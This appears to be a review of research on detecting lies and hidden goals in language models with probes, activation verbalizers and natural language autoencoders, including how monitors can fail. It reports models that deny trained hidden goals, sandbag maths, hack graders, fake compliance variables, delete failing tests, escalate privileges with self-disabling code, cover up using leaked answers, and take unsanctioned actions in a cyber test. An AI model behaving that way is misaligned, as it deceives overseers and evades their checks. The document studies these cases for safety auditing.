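The researchers trained three detectors separately for each organism. The first was a version of the Apollo probe, and the second was their own "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. They trained this second probe on questions about which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The third uses no activations. The researchers ask the model 50 unrelated questions after a response, and the detector classifies the response by the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

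The table compares the median results on lies that a system prompt had requested with those on lies the organisms had learned in training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

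All three got much worse, but balanced accuracy makes the Apollo-style probe look worse than it was. Its AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, which is poor but equal to that of the "did you lie?" probe, so it ranked responses about as well. The Apollo-style probe's threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, was wrong for these organisms.

The decline could come from the training or from the different subjects the organisms lie about. To separate these causes, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the original system prompt about the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether or not the lie comes from training. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. This may be because a prompted model's activations carry traces of the instruction to lie, which are absent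 when the behaviour comes from the weights.

GPT-5.5 Pro, again judging transcripts with their chain of thought, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The paper attributes this partly to the researchers keeping only lies whose chain of thought revealed the model's belief, which gave an advantage to a judge that could read it. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.5 Pro would catch a model whose chain of thought didn't reveal its belief.

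### Weak and strong hopes

The selection problem is hard to avoid because researchers can label a response as a lie only by showing that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. For these organisms, they did so by reading the chain of thought. The test therefore excludes lies that no method can expose, which are the ones an auditor would most want to catch. No one knows how much harder those lies would be for a probe to detect.

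How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. *Did you lie?* distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other ways of examining a model. A moderate signal is enough for this, even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. Researchers can test such a detector on models trained to pursue hidden goals without having to prove what those models believe.

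The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Such claims would be valuable because a model that coherently pursued a dangerous plan over many conversations would probably have to be aware of its goal in many of them. But they require reliable labels and far fewer errors. The paper concludes that the strong hope is far out of reach and that the weak hope remains plausible.

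Even the results in the table may overstate how well the detectors work. No one trained these models to evade the detectors, and because their training began with responses to a system prompt, they may still resemble prompted models. Lies that arose another way could be represented differently inside the model.

### Training on falsehoods that a reader can find

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results in October 2026, partly on the same organisms. They trained their probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Its falsehoods are contextual, so a reader can identify them. They tested whether the probes would also detect introspective falsehoods, which depend on what the model believes.

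About three quarters of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer may be true or false, and so may the reply:

| | Reply: "Yes" | Reply: "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer true | honest | falsehood |
| Earlier answer false | falsehood | honest |

The label can't be inferred from the earlier answer or the reply alone, so a probe has to detect the relation between them. Like Devbunova's four groups of prompts, this design rules out two obvious shortcuts, but a competent reader could still label every transcript from its text.

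Their main probe is itself a small transformer. For the organisms it has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 5,000 for a linear probe on one layer, and it reads six layers at every token of the last question and answer. To test a response, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No":

score = s(Yes) − s(No)

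After a lie, answering "Yes" is another lie and answering "No" is an admission, so the score should be high. Anything in the conversation that raises both values equally, such as a suspicious topic, cancels out.

Two of the three tests of introspective falsehoods depend less on the model's private beliefs than the name suggests. In one, the model is told that an answer key marks a certain option as correct. The model argues for that option, then says it would have given the same answer without the key. This is a lie if the model had always chosen another option when asked neutrally. The probe's AUROC was close to 1 for Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. But the marked option is visible, and a reader who knows the subject can often guess whether the model would have chosen it without the key.

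The other test uses answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions. All four of the study's probe designs scored at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the answers and judged whether they were false, so a reader without the same censorship can do the task from the text alone. The results would matter to someone with access only to censored models, but they don't show that the probes detect anything that isn't in the text. The labels also don't show that the models believed something other than what they said.

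### The same denial from two models

For the third test, on hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven Qwen 3.6 model organisms from *Did you lie?* and trained an eighth, which promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They asked each organism about its own goal and about the goals of the others. An organism that denies its own goal is lying, while its denials of the other goals are true. They kept lies only if the chain of thought revealed the goal, then removed the chain of thought before applying the probe to the activations.

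In one of the paper's comparisons, two organisms deny having the same goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other doesn't have it. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. This is close to the imaginary case of the printers and the airline, in which a text classifier can do no better than chance. Here, though, each organism wrote its own denial, so small differences in style might help a classifier. Running the same denial through both organisms would remove that possibility.

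Probe scores may also differ between organisms for reasons unrelated to lying, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the scale of the scores does differ. The probes can't have learned to tell the organisms apart, because the researchers trained a separate one for each, using FIBS transcripts and no labels about hidden goals. But if every score for one organism were higher, comparing the two would give a high AUROC even if the probes detected no lies.

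Comparisons within a single organism rule this out, since the lies and the true denials come from the same model. The questions still differ, so a probe might only be scoring some topics higher than others. But as with the printers and the airline, this would raise the AUROC for some organisms and lower it for others, and the average would be 0.5 if all topics count equally.

The actual average was 0.87. Neither a fixed preference for certain topics nor a fixed difference between models can explain this. The probes must have responded to whether the goal in the question matched the organism's own.

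That match could affect a probe's output even if the organism's denial were true. The organisms had trained on many questions about their own hidden behaviour, which may have changed their activations most on those topics, and a probe might respond to those changes rather than to lying. Testing this requires an organism whose denial of the same goal is sometimes a lie and sometimes not.

### A goal that depends on the customer

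Hollinsworth and colleagues built the Bird Labs organism for this purpose. A line in its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free user but doesn't mention the goal. The organism recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 questions about GPUs (the chips used to run AI models) from enterprise customers and on none of the 159 from free users. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal, which was a lie to enterprise customers but, as far as its behaviour shows, true for free users.

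The probe followed this difference closely. For enterprise customers, it ranked the false denials above true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of them at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of the true ones. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When asked whether it was supposed to work a company into its advice, the organism answered no in both settings, and the probe scored that answer 7.5 for the enterprise customer and −14.3 for the free user.

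This is the strongest evidence in either study that a probe can read a model-specific state related to lying. The weights and questions are the same in both settings, and the training data included interrogations from both kinds of customer, so neither the model's identity nor familiar questions can fully explain the result. The word "enterprise" appears in the text, but like the year in Anthropic's experiment, it is a trigger for only one model. If the word just raised all the probe's scores, subtracting the "No" score from the "Yes" score would remove most of the effect.

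Something besides lying still seems to raise the scores. For free users, the AUROC was 0.745, so true denials about Bird Labs usually scored higher than true denials about other goals. Possible causes include traces of training on the topic and some knowledge of the goal that the organism retains even when it isn't acting on it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in a sense believes it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would get low scores and could wrongly conclude that it was safe for everyone.

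### The failure on maths

The probe did badly on the organism that gives wrong answers to maths questions in English, with an AUROC of 0.63 and only 5% of the lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the organism didn't fully believe it had the hidden goal. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms write that they know or do something.

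To test this, they placed a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation. The AUROC rose to 0.93, and they conclude that the probe works once the organism has an example of its behaviour. This explanation may be right, but it would cast doubt on the labels in the original test. For every lie in that test, a judge had read the chain of thought and rated the model as definitely lying. If the organism believed it had the goal, the probe missed real lies. If it didn't, the judge's check was unreliable, and the labels for the other organisms are less secure too.

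The improvement is also weak evidence that the probe can find a hidden goal in the model, because once the wrong answer is in the conversation, a reader who can do the maths has evidence against the denial. This makes the falsehood more like the contextual ones in the training data.

### Asking the model instead

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probe with a simple baseline that needs no training. They asked the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how likely it was to admit a lie:

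self-report score = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

Even when an organism always answers "Yes", the probability it assigns to "No" can help distinguish lies from true denials. If that probability is 10% after a lie and 1% after a true denial, with the rest on "Yes", the log-odds of "No" are −2.2 and −4.6, so the lie ranks higher. The table compares this baseline with the probe by recall, in percent, at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

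| Organism | Probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Probe, recall | Self-report, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50 | 35 |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42 | 7 |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37 | 28 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17 | 43 |
| Wrong maths answers | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5 | 6 |
| User is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48 | 74 |
| User is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25 | 61 |
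| Bird Labs (enterprise) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94 | 89 |

The median AUROC was 0.913 for the self-report baseline, which uses two output probabilities, and 0.908 for the probe, so probing the activations had no overall advantage. Self-report did much better on the gender organisms, while the probe did better on the organism that praises Anthropic researchers, so using both might catch more lies than either alone.

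The tie supports the idea that these organisms carry information about their own lies, since two quite different methods can find it, but it weakens the case that a probe is needed to find it. The maths organism's own answers ranked its lies somewhat better than the probe did, which also counts against the view that the probe had little to detect.

But self-report may stop working before the probe does. Smith and colleagues warn that today's lying models often confess readily and that more capable ones probably won't. Developers could also train an organism to give "Yes" the same probability after a lie as after the truth, which would defeat the baseline. It is an open question whether the probe would still work on such an organism, and the answer matters more than the current tie.

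### Why the two studies differ

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe directly with the "did you lie?" probe on the seven shared organisms. Their median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the earlier probe. Several things changed at once:

| | "Did you lie?" probe | FIBS probe in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about cities | 163,016 transcripts, mostly from other models |
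| Activations | One layer, one token | Six layers, every token of the last question and answer |
| Where it reads | The answer to "did you lie?" | The denial itself |
| Honest examples | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | True denials of the other organisms' goals |

The size of the probe explains at least part of the improvement. Linear probes that read a single layer but were trained on FIBS had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The larger probe accounts for about half of the difference between the studies if the comparison uses the best layer, and all of it if the comparison uses the worst. The training data and other changes account for any remaining difference.

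The 0.94 figure also comes from activations computed with the chain of thought still in the conversation. The organism had just written that it had the goal and must deny it, and the activations at the denial could carry that information. For the gender organisms, the average AUROC was 0.95 with the chain of thought and about 0.82 in the main test, which removed the chain of thought and added the follow-up question.

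The studies look further apart than they are because they emphasise different measures. *Did you lie?* gives as its headline result a balanced accuracy of 0.65 at a threshold set in advance, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. In their main test, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies when allowed to wrongly flag 2% of true denials, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69. A looser threshold would raise this figure, but although the probe is better at ranking lies above true denials, it isn't yet a dependable lie detector for an auditor.

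In the same paper's sabotage results, probes outperformed language models that read an agent's actions. These results aren't relevant to this comparison because the sabotage labels came from the visible actions.

### How much a low score can rule out

These figures also show how far the probes are from the strong hope. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and the model denies it. The probe flags 40% of false denials and 2% of true ones. If it flags this denial, the probability that the model has the goal rises to:

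0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

If the probe doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to:

0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 38%

A flag is strong evidence of a lie, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence of honesty. The chance of a lie when there is no flag would be about 6% for a model like the Bird Labs organism with an enterprise customer, which is close to what the strong hope requires. It would be 49% for a model like the maths organism, so the test would have given the auditor almost no information. The auditor wouldn't know which of these the model resembled.

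Asking more questions would help only if the probe's errors were largely independent, but it missed nearly all of the maths organism's lies, which suggests that they are not. The auditor would also need denials known to be true to set the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues could identify such denials because they knew which goals each organism had.

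## Tools that put activations into words

Activation verbalizers are language models that receive the activations of another model, the target, and describe them in ordinary language or answer questions about them. Unlike a probe, which an auditor can train only for a property someone has already thought of, a verbalizer doesn't need a property chosen in advance. But when its description is correct, it is hard to tell whether the information came from the target's internal state, the text the target was processing, or the verbalizer's own knowledge.

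### Putting an activation into a prompt

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. Researchers write a prompt such as "The name of the city is" for a copy of the target, replace one of the copy's activations with one from the target, and let the copy finish the sentence. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations for every token of a text, then inserts those activations into it.

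Activation oracles extend this to more varied training data. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a question with one placeholder token for each activation v. At each placeholder, they add v to the oracle's own early activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector is always as long as the activation it is added to. The oracles learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts, and predict the words before or after an activation's position in a text.

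Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the work, describes a risk of this method. A target model may have registered several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle that receives the same clues may draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's belief.

### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests of verbalizers require activations. In one such test, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. For comparison, they gave the text and the question to a model with no access to the target's activations.

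Across six tests with Llama 3.1 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. Patchscopes did worst even though it made one attempt per layer of the verbalizer and needed only one to be right.

The verbalizer already learned the currencies in training, so it only has to recover the country's name from the activations. To check that this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations at one layer. An ordinary Llama given the rebuilt text also averaged 64%. High scores on these tests therefore show that the activations preserve the input, which anyone with the prompt already has.

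### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues then built a test in which the text alone is not enough to find the answers. They trained the target on biographies of fictional people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The verbalizer never saw the biographies. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that a person's name suggests. A second version shuffles the attributes among the people, and a third uses invented names and attributes. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

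| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15.2 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
| Attributes shuffled | 1.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Names and attributes invented | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The verbalizers did best where they could guess from the names. On the shuffled biographies, their answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the target model had learned. Patchscopes' 11.8% comes mostly from sports and board games, which have few plausible answers, so one of its many attempts could be right by luck.

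Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the invented biographies. LIT averaged 27%, compared with 24% when both models were trained on the biographies, so training the target on them made no measurable difference.

The zeros are harder to interpret because a model can learn a fact without representing it in the particular activations the verbalizer reads, and the verbalizer can't report a fact that those activations don't contain. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the invented facts. But in the test where both models had learned the biographies, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 25% accuracy, with at most ten possible answers per attribute.

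Activation oracles have done better on tests of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on 20 models, each trained by other researchers to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the model as it was before this training, and the prompts didn't reveal the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Since neither the text nor the oracle's training supplied the word, this is good evidence that the oracle read something specific to the model it was reading. Another of their tests is less convincing because the secret was an instruction encoded in the prompt, which a capable reader could decode.

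*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an independent evaluation, includes a test with identical text. A Qwen model solved puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. The researchers picked 54 neutral fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle each fragment's activations from both kinds of puzzle. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. A probe on the same activations would help show whether they contained any information about the missing fact.

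The same researchers asked an oracle what a Qwen model was concealing about topics censored in China. The oracle sometimes revealed more of the censored facts when they gave it no activations. It was built from Qwen, so it already contained those facts, and its training seems to have made it more likely to state them.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026 and now uses them in safety assessments. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a token and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a vector AR(z). Training both copies reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

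loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to a small error more likely. No one has to supply correct descriptions or decide what to ask, so an NLA's descriptions can include something its users hadn't considered. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

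Before this training, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the text and imagined what a language model would be thinking at that point. An NLA's way of describing thoughts therefore starts as an imitation of guesses based only on the text. The rebuilt activations account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the originals at this stage, and 60% to 80% by the end of training.

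### Good reconstructions with false sentences

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is large and represents the topic, and the second is 0.5 if the model suspects a test and −0.5 if it does not. The true activation is (10, −0.5). A description that gets the topic exactly right but falsely reports suspicion gives the reconstruction (10, 0.5), with a squared-error loss of 1. A description that is vaguer about the topic but correctly reports no suspicion gives (8, −0.5), with a loss of 4, so training favours the false description.

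The reconstructor can also learn to compensate when the verbalizer consistently misuses a phrase. If the verbalizer writes "safety evaluation" whenever a text contains melodramatic emails, the reconstructor can learn that the phrase means melodramatic emails. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify an activation, not whether the description is accurate.

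In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured this difference on one public NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor to score descriptions. The NLA's description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%. The test has just 35 cases and assumes that the original descriptions were true. If some already contained errors, the 60.2% figure may slightly understate the reconstructor's accuracy.

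Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions against the text for invented content. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. True claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, and deleting them harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though this was too noisy to verify individual claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two copies probably hadn't developed a private code.

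All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify, so they don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what the model suspects or intends. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy near the end of training. But the judge that gave the reward also had only the text and sampled continuations of it, and claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalized.

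### Suspicions that Claude did not mention

The best-known NLA results concern evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Claude knew it was being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never mentioned a test, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

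These are shares of transcripts, not of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it as aware if a grader flagged the description of any one of them. If flags occurred independently with probability p, the share of flagged transcripts would be:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This equals 26% when p is about 0.6%. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but that sample is too small to rule out false flags at that rate. The low figure for real conversations shows that the grader rarely raises false alarms on ordinary text, but benchmark problems produce more borderline descriptions. For instance, the grader counted "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although the phrase may describe only what the problem looks like. The researchers say the rates are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure how strongly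 Claude believes it is being tested.

Someone who read only the prompts could also have found far more signs of testing in SWE-bench than in ordinary conversations. The benchmark is public, its problems have a recognisable format, and some NLA descriptions mention it by name. One would therefore expect the contrast between 26% and under 1% even if the NLA's descriptions reflected only what the text looked like. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work were also flagged, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

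Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The awareness rate fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several differences were within the noise. A prompt reader would probably have reported less awareness too. In the second, they left the prompts unchanged and steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. The rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations, including some where Claude never mentioned a test. A prompt reader could not have detected this change. The second test shows that an NLA can report a concept that researchers have added to the activations, but it doesn't show that the 26% came from a similar signal in the unsteered model.

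They argue that a verbalizer is less likely than a reader of the whole transcript to infer on its own that the text is a test, because it receives only one activation. But the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and may have learned as much about SWE-bench as the target has. An activation that represents a bug in a well-known Python project might be enough for it to infer that the task comes from SWE-bench, as with the Irish user. The test by Li and colleagues would require a target that recognises the benchmark and a verbalizer that has never encountered it.

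### What the descriptions add to the text

Bazzani and Mossing compared NLA descriptions with the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. The NLA had made Qwen's understanding of the text easier to use, but it hadn't revealed anything that a stronger model would miss in the text.

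They also tested whether the NLA's descriptions reveal a fact about the model itself, the cause of a mistake. Qwen answered a question in which a symbol that had marked 30 correct answers now marked a wrong one. A judge read the NLA's description of the symbol and estimated whether the symbol had caused Qwen's mistake. Training the NLA past an early stage didn't improve the judge's score. Neither did a better NLA design, although it helped on most other tests. This may be because the activation contains little about what Qwen would have done without the symbol.

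*Would this change your answer?* found the same limit in unplanned behaviour. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and judged whether a given edit to the prompt would change what the target model did. Access to activation oracles or NLAs did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone for either of two target models. When an edit did change the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the NLA output only 0.6% of the time.

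NLAs have helped to uncover a motive trained into a model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It then taught the model to exploit those biases secretly. An AI auditor with an NLA, but no access to the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

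However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built this NLA from the model under audit, so the verbalizer had also been trained on information about the study. Given an activation that only represents adding chocolate to a recipe, one of the supposed biases, it might add details of the study from its own training. Those details would still help an auditor by revealing how Anthropic trained the model, but they would not show that the model was thinking about the study as it wrote the recipe. Reading the same activations with an NLA built from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the model's thoughts from the verbalizer's additions.

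## Internal readings in AI companies' safety reports

Anthropic uses probes and verbalizers to examine new Claude models and publishes some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It also uses these results in broader arguments about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies) that no one has noticed. One is the company's alignment assessment, which for Claude Mythos 5 included readings of the model's activations.

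### Features labelled as manipulation

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model describes a search for bad behaviour during training that used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

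Each direction d is called a feature, and f is how active it is. For most features, f is zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. A label such as "strategic manipulation" is therefore their summary of those texts.

Anthropic chose features related to deception, distress and other concerns. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about manipulation. Staff reviewed the most worrying ones.

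With many features, this threshold produces many false alarms. If 50 features each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts independently, about 40% of those transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A flag is a reason to read the transcript, but it is weak evidence of manipulation.

Outside this search, Anthropic examined features in its staff's own coding sessions. In one session, an early version of the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterward. In a code comment, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model wrote this, and a verbalizer produced the description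 "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic concluded that the model had represented its action as a rule violation and then taken steps to hide it. The company did not see this behaviour in the final version.

A security engineer might have reached the same conclusion from the transcript, where the model called its approach "sneaky". Anthropic does not compare the features with a language model reading the same text. Another useful test would be to show the model the same code but attribute it to a different author. If the concealment features were just as active, they would represent what the code does, regardless of who wrote it.

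A second case supports this reading. After a safety filter blocked a script containing a dangerous setting, the model planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the model as considering the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check and did not show that it thought this was wrong. The same may be true of the self-disabling code.

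Anthropic also draws conclusions from inactive features. In a third case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model found the answer by accident. The model then used the leaked answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. It wrote in its reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader of that text could have caught the cover-up. The claim that the search was accidental depends more on the internal reading, but Anthropic does not measure how often these features stay inactive when a model breaks a rule on purpose.

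### Unspoken awareness of tests

Much of the alignment assessment consists of automated audits, in which an AI investigator places the model in invented situations that the model may recognise as tests.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed audits that openly mentioned testing and applied a verbalizer to the activation just before each of the model's replies. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, most of them unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. As a control, it examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in seven, or 0.3%. In the audits, 28.7% of conversations contained at least one sign of unspoken awareness.

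The text itself could explain the contrast, as with the SWE-bench figures for Opus 4.6. In one audit, a user tries to buy weapons-grade uranium from a dark web shop run by the model, a scenario that most human readers would also suspect was a test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, compares three measures of evaluation awareness:

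- **Probes.** Three directions come from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing a conversation. For each direction, Anthropic takes the highest score among 300 sampled tokens and expresses it in standard deviations from the average for real coding sessions. It then averages the three results.
- **Verbalizer.** A natural language autoencoder describes the activations at the same tokens, and a grader counts the share of descriptions that mention a test.
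- **Follow-up question.** The model rates how likely it is that the conversation was a test.

All three measures distinguished the audits from real coding sessions overall, but their results differed in particular cases. On audits built from real sessions, probe scores were about the same as for actual use, while the verbalizer and the model's own ratings indicated much more awareness. The measures were positively but weakly correlated. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may have several aspects, or that some of the measures may be noisy or flawed.

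As a check, Mythos Preview rated each audit scenario from 1 to 10 for how suspicious it was. All the measures rose with this rating, which Anthropic takes as some evidence that they track something real. But Mythos Preview had no access to Mythos 5's activations, so the measures may reflect how contrived a scenario looks, which any capable reader could judge.

Researchers could use the same ratings as a baseline and check whether, among scenarios with equal ratings, the internal readings still predict when Mythos 5 will mention a test. For a stricter check, they could run Mythos 5's transcripts through an older Claude model and use that model's own verbalizer to describe its activations. If those descriptions mentioned tests as often as Mythos 5's did, the readings would give no evidence of a suspicion specific to Mythos 5.

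Even a reliable sign of evaluation awareness would not show how that awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Knowing that it is being tested might lead a model to do more harm if it assumes that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. A useful monitor would need to distinguish the thought "this is a test" from "these systems are not real".

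### Awareness of a grader

During training, a program or another AI model grades much of Claude's work. If Claude learns to write for the grader, it may behave differently when there isn't one.

Anthropic found two examples in Mythos Preview. In the first, the model used macros (small scripts inside a document) despite an instruction not to, then added a variable called "No_macro_used", set it to "True" and never used it. The verbalizer's output described this as an attempt to fool a checker, although the model's text mentioned no checker. In the second, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, and the verbalizer's output described worry about a penalty. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected either decision. A reader could also have guessed the variable's purpose from its name, and the instructions in the second example mentioned a reward.

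The Mythos 5 study was more systematic, though it used a different version of the model from the one released. Anthropic divided its coding tasks by whether the risk of the model exploiting an AI grader was high or low. A verbalizer described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. Claude then judged whether the descriptions showed unspoken awareness of a grader and whether the model was trying to exploit it. Signs of exploitation appeared almost only in the high-risk tasks.

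However, Claude also received a summary of the training task when it made these judgments. If the summary made exploitation seem likely, Claude may have interpreted ambiguous descriptions as signs of exploitation. Hiding the summary would remove this possible bias.

Probes gave some independent support. Anthropic built the probes' directions by comparing the sentence "The Assistant is writing code:" with versions that mentioned training and grading. Among high-risk tasks, the probes scored higher on transcripts that Claude had judged to show awareness. This suggests a real difference in the activations, but the transcripts might also have differed in wording. Anthropic also looked for a matching sparse-autoencoder feature but did not find one.

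Signs of awareness became more common during training on high-risk tasks. A text monitor found the same trend but flagged far fewer transcripts. This monitor is the study's closest equivalent to a text baseline, but it searched only for reasoning that referred to nonexistent instructions or guidelines. A fairer comparison would have a language model read each transcript and judge whether its author seemed to be writing for a grader.

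### Steering as a causal test

Anthropic uses steering to test whether the model acts on what these readings detect. To suppress a direction v, it subtracts a multiple of v from the activations at every layer:

h′ = h − αv

Subtracting any direction from a model's activations might make the model less careful, so Anthropic also subtracts control directions. One comes from the difference between the model's activations on "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". If subtracting v changes behaviour much more than subtracting a range of controls does, the effect probably depends on something v represents.

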